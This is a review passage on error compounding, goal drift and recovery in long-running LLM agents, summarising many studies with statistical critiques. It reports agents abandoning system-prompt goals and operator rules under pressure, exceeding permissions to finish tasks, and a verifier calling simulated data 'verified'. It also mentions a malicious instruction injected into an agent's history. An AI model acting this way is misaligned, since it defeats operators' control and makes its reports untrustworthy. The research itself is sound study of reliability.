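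To test the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inserted error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

With an error-free history, the largest models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell consistently as the share of inserted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with a long history but remained vulnerable to errors in it. However, Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason before they answer, kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning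 did not refer back to the earlier answers.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), earlier mistakes in the conversation reduced performance by 10% to 62%, depending on the model, and models became more susceptible as more turns contained mistakes. The inserted mistakes were chosen at random from multiple-choice options, so models were copying answers they might have been unlikely to give on their own.

Reasoning doesn't always remove an error's influence, even when the model notices the error. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases in which a model had explicitly and correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still performed much worse than it did without the draft. Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than they did without it.

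An inserted error can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. The model had to number each record and report whether its code had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps of ordinary runs. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's own past numbers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct number preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, after a median of one step.

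In the three-state chain, Sinha and colleagues' result corresponds to a higher error rate after an error, while Serval's corresponds to a recovery rate close to zero. The remedies differ accordingly. Serval's reminder supplied the correct state from outside. Sinha and colleagues improved performance by removing older turns from the model's context. They also asked models to check their previous answers, with mixed results.

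### Errors that remain in the world

Removing old errors from the context works for a running total because the errors exist only in the text. An agent's errors may also have changed files, accounts or databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference by stopping agents mid-task, editing the history and letting another model continue.

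In Pakhomov and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 319 points where an agent filling in a plan had saved a wrong value, with four versions of the history. The researchers scored the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end. This score differs from a recovery rate per step.

| History given to the model | Entries correct at the end |
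|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value, but the false record led to worse results than leaving the history alone. One likely reason is that a model is less likely to revisit an entry marked as done in its history. This can't fully explain the loss, because much of it occurred on other entries. Most runs also used all 24 allowed steps, so some might have made further corrections with more steps.

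In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues showed the next model a message reporting that an agent's change to a database had either succeeded or failed. They independently varied whether the change was actually present in the database.

| Message in the history | Task success with the change absent | With the change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Accurate messages gave better results in both columns. A history without visible errors can therefore make an agent that acts on the world less likely to recover. The failure message also said that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

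### Errors that breed errors

The chance of an error-free run depends only on the hazard of a first error at each step. Self-conditioning starts only after that error, so it can't explain why few long runs are free of errors.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step until its first error and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of making no errors, the same as an agent whose error rate stays at 1%. But it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of 1. If the task can still succeed with up to two errors, the chance of success falls from 92% to 45%.

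The same example shows that p^N can be misleading when errors are correlated. The agent gets 95.7% of all its steps right on average. Raising that figure to the hundredth power gives a 1.2% chance of an error-free run, but the true chance is 37%. The average is low because most of the errors occur in the minority of steps that come after a first error.

In Sinha and colleagues' uninterrupted runs, Qwen3-32B, the best performer in their main test, was almost perfect on the first turn but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Self-conditioning cannot have caused the first mistake in a run, because the history contained no earlier errors. The same applies to Zhao's chains, where the score depends on the first wrong value in the answer. Something else, such as longer input or more reasoning, must have raised the hazard.

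### The effect on p^N forecasts

Using p^N to forecast success on a longer task, with p estimated from short tasks or single subtasks, relies on several assumptions that the experiments contradict. These false assumptions can make the forecast too high or too low.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A step is as hard in a long task as in a short one | Zhao's shared steps | Too high |
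| The error rate is constant during a run | The second half of Zhao's 48-step chains | Too high |
| The task requires every listed subtask | Selective grading by Wan and colleagues | Too low |
| Subtasks succeed or fail independently | Failures concentrated in a few of Wan and colleagues' worlds | Too low |
| Agents never recover from errors | Corrections after reminders in Serval's runs | Too low if the task allows correction |
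| An error does not affect later steps | Errors inserted by Sinha and colleagues | None for error-free runs, too high if the task tolerates some errors |

Serval's ledger also gives evidence of a rising error rate. The model wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. The counter showed no such rise, so a single value of p may not describe every kind of step, even within one run.

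The biases have opposite signs, so they can cancel. In Wan and colleagues' chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed success rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points when averaged over worlds, although there were large differences in individual worlds. At 20 subtasks, the gap between the averages was 33 points.

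## Measured drift in conversations and agent runs

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model assumes that something pulls drift back towards a fixed level. Some researchers who have measured drift report scores that level off, while others report scores that grow or runs that switch abruptly from one goal to another. They use very different scores, and most of their runs are short.

### Eight turns of rewriting, ten of customer service

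The main evidence that drift levels off comes from Dongre and colleagues, who measured models' divergence from GPT-4.1. In their first experiment, which lasted eight turns, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, each message added a conflicting request, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the second experiment, the models played tau-bench customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, for about ten turns.

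Divergence fluctuated in both experiments without a clear upward trend. In the rewriting task, it settled at around 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and somewhat higher for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the simulated customers, three models averaged between 5.8 and 6.9. Reminding the customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered these averages by 6% to 12%. The reminders also raised an AI judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their role and goal, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

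The exact divergence levels are doubtful, because a second table comparing runs with and without reminders gives 0.25 to 0.53 without them, less than a tenth of the other figures. Dongre and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also say that reminders consistently shift divergence downward, but in the rewriting task their estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

A model can also have high divergence without drifting. If a small model phrases things differently from GPT-4.1, its divergence will be high starting at the first turn, even if it follows its instructions throughout.

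### Can ten turns show a plateau?

Eight-turn runs can rule out explosive growth in divergence but not slow growth. For Llama 3.1 70B, the unexplained variation from one turn to the next had a standard deviation of 4.3. This gives a trend fitted to eight turns a standard error of about 0.66 per turn, so growth of 1 per turn would usually go undetected. Over another 100 turns, that growth would raise divergence from 15 to 115.

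As statistical evidence for a pull, Dongre and colleagues report that every regression of change in drift on current drift had a negative slope. But short random walks also tend to give negative slopes, because the highest point in a short series usually has lower points after it. The reported rank correlations are consistent with fits to only seven changes per model. For a random walk of that length, the fitted slope averages roughly −0.6, although the true slope is zero. Most of the reported slopes are near −1, which suggests a pull, but seven points cannot exclude a random walk with much confidence. The bootstrapped confidence intervals exclude a slope of zero, but bootstrapping does not remove the bias toward negative slopes.

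The choice of simulated users also matters. A customer-service agent keeps asking for an order number, a travel date or a confirmation, and each question brings the customer back to the original goal. Some of the apparent pull toward that goal may therefore come from the agent's questions. An agent working alone on a codebase has no partner to redirect it, and its context fills with its own earlier actions.

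### Competing goals in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents that had to act on a goal for longer. Each agent managed a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt gave it one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while news articles and emails pushed it towards another, such as profit. Each step was one trading quarter and usually included several tool calls. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal fell below the share in a run without pressure.

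After 30 steps with a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on it, reduced drift significantly for all four. With the weaker prompt and profit as the goal, the more capable models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

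The order reversed in a harder test, in which agents temporarily pursued the other goal for up to 64 steps and then had ten steps to return to their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. All the models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that conflicted with their goal.

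Length alone does not seem to explain this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token of the same total length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as Sinha and colleagues' models copied inserted errors. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not significant.

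Their score also doesn't show when drift happened, because it covers all purchases since the start of the evaluation. Suppose an agent has the same budget every quarter, invests correctly for 15 quarters and then switches permanently to the wrong goal. Its score stays at 0 until quarter 15 and then climbs gradually to 0.5 at quarter 30, although its behaviour changed all at once. An agent that starts with the wrong goal and recovers completely after 15 quarters also finishes at 0.5.

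### Newer models inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with a score that reflects the agent's current state, so the score can return to zero if the agent recovers. GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at or near zero for all 30 steps.

Most of these models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Within the next ten steps, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Recovery also depended on the task. In a similar test in a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well.

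Some of the slow recovery in the trading simulation came from the inherited portfolio. In a longer version of the test, several models put new money into the right stocks after taking over but did not sell the wrong ones. If an agent inherits 30 equal quarterly purchases of the wrong stocks and then makes ten correct ones, its score is still 0.75. A recovery rate fitted to the decline in that score would mostly measure how fast the portfolio grows.

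In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Over the next ten steps, agents nearly always followed either the new goal or the old one perfectly. An average score of 0.5 would then mean that about half the runs were at 0 and half at 1. In an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with the same average, most runs would usually be near 0.5.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule-breaking increased during a run. Each coding agent received 12 requests and one rule, while comments in the code argued against the rule. In one setting, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on a cached login, and the comments argued for checking the login again. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, doing so in all ten runs by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule at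 every request in one of its ten runs and never broke it in the other nine.

The order of the requests was random, so the rise for GPT-5 mini did not come from harder requests at the end. But the comments accumulated, so the pressure on the agent also increased. Under pressure, agents often abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but rarely abandoned rules that protected either. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and sometimes broke a privacy rule.

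### Thousands of steps in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift over much longer sessions. They collected 57 real working sessions, mostly software development, including one with 9,643 agent steps. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation, asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. An AI judge rated from 0 to 3 how well each answer kept to an assistant's usual manner, for example by not claiming personal preferences. The drift score was how far this rating fell below the rating for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

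Drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software shortens the history to save space, made little difference, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 compactions. In tests from September 2026, drift varied widely between models, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Claude Sonnet 5, the model that Ding and colleagues tested on all 57 sessions, averaged about 0.17 with the main judge, but its average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges.

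The flat pattern may partly reflect the study's design. In the main measurements, the model received only about 30,000 characters of the session at each checkpoint, so it had no more text at late checkpoints than at early ones. When the model received the full history, drift changed by 0.01 from start to end, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.18. This interval rules out a very large rise but not a doubling of drift.

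Text from an unrelated session produced about the same drift as the real history. The models therefore seem to respond quickly to the kind of text in their context, and little of the drift seems to build up step by step. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the 23 models in their main comparison drift over long histories of their own.

### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to a version of the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one sweet now and two later. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could wait or end the run by claiming the smaller reward. The study covered 84,540 runs with eight models under 64 combinations of conditions.

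Agents made an early claim in 17.6% of runs, and more than a third of these claims came at the first step. Runs that lasted to the end account for nearly all of the reported average of 16.5 steps, so most early claims must have come much sooner. The median of about 17 steps that Bogdanov and colleagues give for the time of an early claim therefore cannot be right.

The role given to the agent had the largest effect on the hazard. Compared with an agent playing an adult, an agent playing a child had 8.7 times the odds of claiming at any step, and one playing an older person had 5.6 times the odds. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds by 10%. Seeing what other agents chose made no detectable difference.

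The shape of the hazard varied between models. It was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o mini, concentrated at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and high at both ends for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. The early peaks could come from pooling different conditions, just as mixing easy and hard tasks makes a hazard appear to fall. Pooling alone cannot produce a late rise, so that rise is better evidence of a change within runs. However, the prompts included how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so the rise may depend on agents knowing that the run was about to end.

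An early claim also may not count as a failure. The rules allowed it, and an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions when it eats one.

### The 42% fall in *Agent Drift*

The most dramatic figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), where drift reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%. Rath simulated 847 workflows and did not observe any deployed agents. The simulation imitates teams of agents built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and its parameters determine which outputs count as correct. The 18-month observation windows mentioned in the paper are also simulated, although some passages read like field data.

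Rath measures drift with an index that combines 12 components, and compares workflows that score below 0.70 with those above 0.85. One component is how often a human has to intervene, so the reported tripling of human interventions in drifting workflows follows partly from how Rath defined the groups. In the simulation, drift also accelerates after about 300 interactions, which is a prediction to test on real agents. Neither this result nor the 42% fall should be used to estimate a drift rate.

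### Different scores, different return rates

The studies of actual models measure quantities that can move independently.

| Study | What the score measures | Could it show a return? |
|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | Difference from GPT-4.1's next-token probabilities | Yes |
| Arike and colleagues | Purchases that conflict with the goal, since the start of the evaluation | Only slowly, because old purchases still count |
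| Menon and colleagues | Current investments or queue order that conflict with the goal | Yes, but unsold stocks delay it |
| Saebo and colleagues | Whether the code for each request breaks a rule | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | Departure from an assistant's usual manner | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | First early claim of a reward | No, because the run ends |

A model can obey every rule and still diverge a great deal from GPT-4.1. Breaking a rule can also add very little to the average divergence. In one of Saebo and colleagues' settings, an agent broke a privacy rule by writing "False" instead of "True" in a single line of code. If the tested model gives "False" a probability of 99% and the reference model gives it 1%, the divergence is 4.5 at that word but averages only 0.009 over a 500-token answer that is otherwise identical.

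*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) separately reports task success, drift, and task success without a violation for 13 models. An agent that completes its task by exceeding its permissions counts as successful on the first measure but not on the third.

Ding and colleagues' tests of a reminder on Claude Sonnet 5 show directly that return rates can differ. The reminder was a short exchange that restated how an assistant should behave and gave an example of a brief answer. Its effect on the model's manner lasted for at least 100 messages with no clear decline. In a separate test, it raised compliance with strict output formats by 12.9 percentage points immediately, but by only 3.3 points about 100 messages later. If that decline were exponential, the benefit would halve about every 50 messages, though this estimate rests on two noisy points. Reminders scheduled by the model's manner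 alone could therefore leave long periods with little improvement in formatting.

### Telling a pull from a random walk or a lasting change

Most of these studies plot average drift curves, which cannot distinguish mean reversion from sudden, permanent changes. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance at each step of switching permanently to the wrong goal, and its drift score then jumps from 0 to 1. Averaged over many runs, drift is 0.65 after 10 steps, 0.88 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. This curve rises and levels off just as the mean of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process does, even though drift never decreases in any run. Plots of individual runs would show the difference, since each would contain at most one jump.

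Researchers could distinguish a pull from a random walk by comparing the spread between runs at two times. If all runs start with the same drift, the variance of a random walk doubles whenever the number of turns doubles. With a pull of recovery rate γ, the variance at turn 2t is only 1 + exp(−2γt) times the variance at turn t. For γ = 0.01, the ratio is 1.90 between turns 5 and 10, and 1.14 between turns 100 and 200. Reliably telling 1.90 from 2 would take more than 6,000 runs, even if drift were scored without error. Telling 1.14 from 2 would take about 60, so a few dozen long runs are much more useful for detecting a weak pull than thousands of short ones.

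Researchers can also push an agent away from its usual behaviour and see whether it returns. Menon and colleagues' takeovers did this for ten steps. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a related test on agents that can modify themselves. The experimenters edited an agent, reversed the visible edit and measured how much of the change in behaviour remained. On average, 78% remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests a lasting change. However, the comparison assumes that the unedited agent has zero drift. If two runs of an unedited agent would also differ, part of the remaining change is ordinary variation. Following the agents for longer would show whether the rest fades.

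Any of these tests also needs an estimate of measurement noise, which can look like a pull. If a judge rates one answer too harshly, the next score will probably be better even if the agent has not changed. Researchers can estimate this noise by using Ding and colleagues' method of copying a session to score the same moment several times. The variation between those scores is noise, and only the remaining variation over time can show how the agent drifts.

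## What recorded runs show about errors and recovery

Recorded runs of real agents are the natural source for the three-state chain's error, recovery and breach rates. But many collections contain only failed runs, and studies that observe recovery usually count it per attempt or per goal instead of per step.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues use the Alex Turner run as an introductory example. For the study itself, they had Claude, a language model, read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Claude recorded the earliest error that led to each failure, any evidence against that error, and how the agents responded.

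The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent received this evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

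An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). No response fully removed the error, although four removed part of it. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so they fell back into the same loop.

The study recorded only errors that contributed to a run's failure, and all 95 runs failed. These figures therefore leave out any error that was fully corrected, and they don't show that the recovery rate is zero. Some of the runs did contain recoveries. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the 95 runs, and in 11 of those Claude placed it later than they had. In most of these 11 runs, the agents had repaired the mistake that the humans marked and then failed because of another one.

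The 88% figure has the same limitation. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it. Agents act on the evidence in 800 runs and fail in 24 of those, but they ignore it in the other 200 and fail in all of them. Agents would then have ignored the evidence in 89% of the failed runs (200 of 224), even though they acted on it in 80% of all runs.

Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude placed the error later than the human label, but they did not measure how well Claude agrees with people following the same instructions. The human labels provide a partial check, although they answer a slightly different question. Claude's labels matched them exactly in 40 of the 88 runs and were within one step in 52. The finding that errors enter early has better support. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) manually annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs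 totalling more than 63,000 steps, and also found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible.

Some runs ended for reasons largely unrelated to an earlier error. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by the Magentic-One system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no model had written.

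### Does an early error mean a falling error rate?

If runs contain several errors, a constant error rate can also put the first one early. For the median first error to come 0.18 of the way through a run, runs would need to average about 3.7 errors, each serious enough to cause failure. About 91% of failed runs would contain at least two such errors. Claude recorded a second, independent error that reached the failure in at most 36% of runs, so errors seem to be concentrated near the start.

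But the length of a failed run depends on the error. The Alex Turner agent made its last important mistake at about action 17 of 98 and then spent 81 actions waiting, so the mistake came 0.17 of the way through the run. If the software had stopped the run five actions after the mistake, the same mistake would have come 0.77 of the way through. The relative position of an error in a failed run therefore can't be converted into an error rate per step.

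### One unusual tool call and the next

Collections that include successful runs avoid part of this problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks included editing files and managing calendars. In 515 model-task pairs, some of the three runs succeeded and others failed. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each pair, so neither the model nor the task could explain the difference.

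Lee counted a tool call as off-path if most successful runs of the task by models from other families did not use that tool. Across 35,045 pairs of successive calls, an off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Lee concludes that deviations reinforce themselves and build up until the run fails.

The measured effect fades too quickly to build up much. In a two-state chain with these rates, an off-path call raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, 5.2 at the one after and 1.2 at the third. In total, it leads to about 0.3 further off-path calls. The method underestimates the effect in short runs, but probably by only about five points, so a corrected effect would still fade within a few calls.

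Off-path calls are also not necessarily errors. An agent that converts ten files with an uncommon tool makes ten off-path calls in a row and may finish the task correctly. Successful runs showed nearly as much persistence (20.7 points) as failed ones (24.7 points).

The comparison is weaker evidence that unusual tool calls cause failure than it appears. Random sampling explains why two runs of the same model on the same task differ, but it does not assign tool calls at random within a run. If the agent misreads the task at the start, that mistake can lead to both unusual tool calls and failure, and forcing the agent to use the usual tools would not correct it. Lee acknowledges that such an unobserved cause is possible and proposes an experiment that would change the agent's path partway through a run.

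Lee also argues that decisive mistakes don't happen early, because successful and failed runs used similar tools until about three quarters of the way through. But tool names, like the action labels in a Markov chain, can be the same whether or not the agent's beliefs are right. An error can therefore occur early, as Wang and colleagues found, and not affect the choice of tools until much later.

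Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs did. The average success rate across the 515 combinations was 49.4%, so restarted runs should achieve about half the gain even if they followed the path no more closely than average.

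### Retries under larger workloads

The best data on recovery come from *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), which ran five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks. It measured workload by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a reference solution. The smallest tasks used up to 64,000 tokens and the largest between about 500,000 and a million. Each task had many local goals, such as publishing a page or delivering a bag, and the environment notified the agent when its work on a goal failed a check.

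Liu and colleagues followed each failed goal to see whether it passed a later check.

| Outcome after a failed check | Smallest workload | Largest workload |
|---|---|---|
| Passed within three further checks | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Passed within seven further checks | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Did not pass, fewer than seven further checks | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Failed all seven further checks | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Four extra checks raised recovery by only about 3.5 percentage points at either workload. The increase would be much larger if the chance of recovery were the same at every check. At the smallest workload, recovery within three checks was 84.4%, which would correspond to a 46% chance per check and 98.7% recovery within seven.

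Some of the shortfall comes from agents that stopped trying. A model in which an agent has a constant chance of fixing a goal and a constant chance of giving up on it after each failed check can match the first two rows of the table. At the smallest workload, however, it predicts that only about 0.06% of failed goals would fail all seven further checks, while the actual figure was 1.7%. A small group of failures must have been much harder to fix than the rest, similar to the mixture of quick and slow recoveries on OSWorld.

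Nearly all of the gap between workloads comes from goals that agents rechecked fewer than seven times. Agents also gave up on whole tasks more readily at the largest workload. There, 54% of the failed final answers that Liu and colleagues could measure came when the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left, compared with 2.4% at the smallest workload. Persistence does not explain the whole gap, because among failed goals that agents rechecked at least once, about 94% eventually passed at the smallest workload and 82% at the largest.

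Losing access to earlier results made errors more common but did not prevent most recoveries. When compaction had removed a result that the agent needed, 77.2% of goals passed their first check, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context. After further attempts, the rates rose to 89.8% and 91.8%, but agents missing the result needed twice as many extra checks on average.

These results count against using one recovery rate for tasks of every size. They don't show that recovery becomes less likely as a run goes on, because Liu and colleagues compared different tasks and did not sort the failures by when they happened. The mix of business environments among the failures also changed with workload. Between the smallest and largest workloads, recovery within seven checks fell by 8.4 points for Grok 4.6 but by 22.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

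The software around the model may matter as much as the model. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time with the study's standard software and 84% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two setups differed in their tools and in how they shortened the history, so the cause of the gap is unclear. A recovery rate measured with one setup may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

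### Errors that come without a warning

The agents in SkillHorizon received an explicit message when a check failed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested what happens without one. Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks involving file systems, trading, travel bookings and similar services, and introduced one fault into each run. Some faults produced an error message, while others made the tool return a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. A language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and Kraishan checked a sample of these judgements by hand.

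The last column of the table shows how often a run left the system in the same final state as a separate fault-free run of the same model.

| Fault | Agent flagged a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The true detection rates are probably lower, because agents flagged a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. If agents also raise false alarms at that rate when they miss a fault, they detect about 88% of explicit errors and 44% of wrong values. Telling agents to check every result did not help. The two models Kraishan tested with this instruction flagged 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without it.

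The evidence that recovery depends on detection is weak. Agents reached the fault-free state in 55.6% of runs where they flagged the fault and 55.7% of runs where they didn't. Among runs with the same type of fault, flagging was associated with better recovery, but the link became too weak to distinguish from chance once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

Kraishan's measure of recovery partly explains this. A wrong value that the agent only reads can make its report to the user false while leaving the system's final state correct. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in different states more than a third of the time, so a single comparison run is a noisy standard. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

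Detection and repair can also move in opposite directions. Models that reason before acting flagged faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and their overall recovery was about the same. It would therefore help to treat the recovery rate as the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance that the response removes it. For example, some agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs flagged a problem but kept the false belief.

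The faults Kraishan studied came from the tools, and the errors in the insertion experiments came from the researchers. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to notice. For example, a message sent to the wrong colleague produces no error message and may look like a success. The six models are also well behind the best current ones.

### Effects that a restart cannot undo

Restoring an agent's memory does not cancel a payment or unsend a message. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines a change as irreversible if the agent, using only what it knows at the time, has no operation that would restore the previous state. Reversibility therefore depends on the agent's tools and information as well as on the action. The agent that renamed its account could change the name back only if it could still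 find out the old name.

None of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs changed an outside system, so they provide no evidence about such effects. Even so, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover from a common problem with actions that affect outside systems. An agent sends a request to renew a subscription, the payment service charges the customer, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

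One study tested agents built on two small open models in 12 simulated workflows. It paired each run in which the confirmation of a request was lost with a fault-free run from the same starting conditions. The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When they had completed the fault-free run, they recovered from the lost confirmation in the paired run only 46.7% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. Simply retrying the request caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

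The chance of a breach depended heavily on the service, which that average doesn't show. Five workflows had no protection against repeated requests, and simple retries caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. In another, the database rejected the repeated change, so there were no duplicates. The rate was 60% for the subscription renewal and 35% for a wire transfer. Repeated runs of the same workflow therefore shared a level of risk, as they share a difficulty factor in a frailty model.

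Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four workflows with faults at three different times.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a label that lets some services recognise repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
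| Check whether the change happened, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a request fails before it changes anything, retrying is harmless and the recovery method makes no difference. A half-finished change is much harder to repair, because the agent has to work out which parts are complete and needs tools to finish or reverse the rest. Checking before retrying helped in only one of the four workflows. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 workflows recognise repeated requests, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates and no change to the models.

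The retry rule was part of the software, so these results are better evidence about agent design than about the models' judgement. They also come from simulated services with one fault per run. Even so, they show a gap in the three-state chain, which treats recovery and breach as separate risks although an attempt to recover can cause a breach.

Suppose each repair attempt fixes the error with probability u and causes an irreversible breach with probability v. More frequent attempts raise both the recovery rate and the breach rate. If breaches have no other cause, the share of errors that end in failure is v/(u + v), however quickly the agent responds. With u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, an agent that responds to every error immediately still fails after one error in five. At an error rate of 0.03, its long-run hazard is 0.0059 per step. The earlier chain with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 recovers more slowly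 but has a lower hazard, 0.0046.

### Training a model to roll back

El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small language model to handle recovery for a larger agent. The small model works backwards through the run from the step that a separate detector flags as the likely start of drift. It judges whether each step served the task, lists any changes the agent made and uses the tools' documentation to judge whether those changes can be reversed. Once it has found a series of good steps, it either rolls the agent back to a point before the drift or refers the case to a person.

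In one test of recovery by rollback, a malicious instruction was inserted into the history of an agent based on GPT-4o as it worked on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The instruction led the agent only to read information, so a rollback could fully correct the error. Without recovery, the agent completed no tasks. With a small trained model handling recovery, it completed 27.5%, compared with 35.3% when there was no malicious instruction. The same small model without the training recovered nothing.

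The difference from the fault-free result is about three tasks. In a second test, the fault-free rate for the same kind of agent was 42.5%, so chance variation is about as large as that difference. The results also exclude tasks that the small model wrongly referred to a person, which makes automatic recovery look better than it was.

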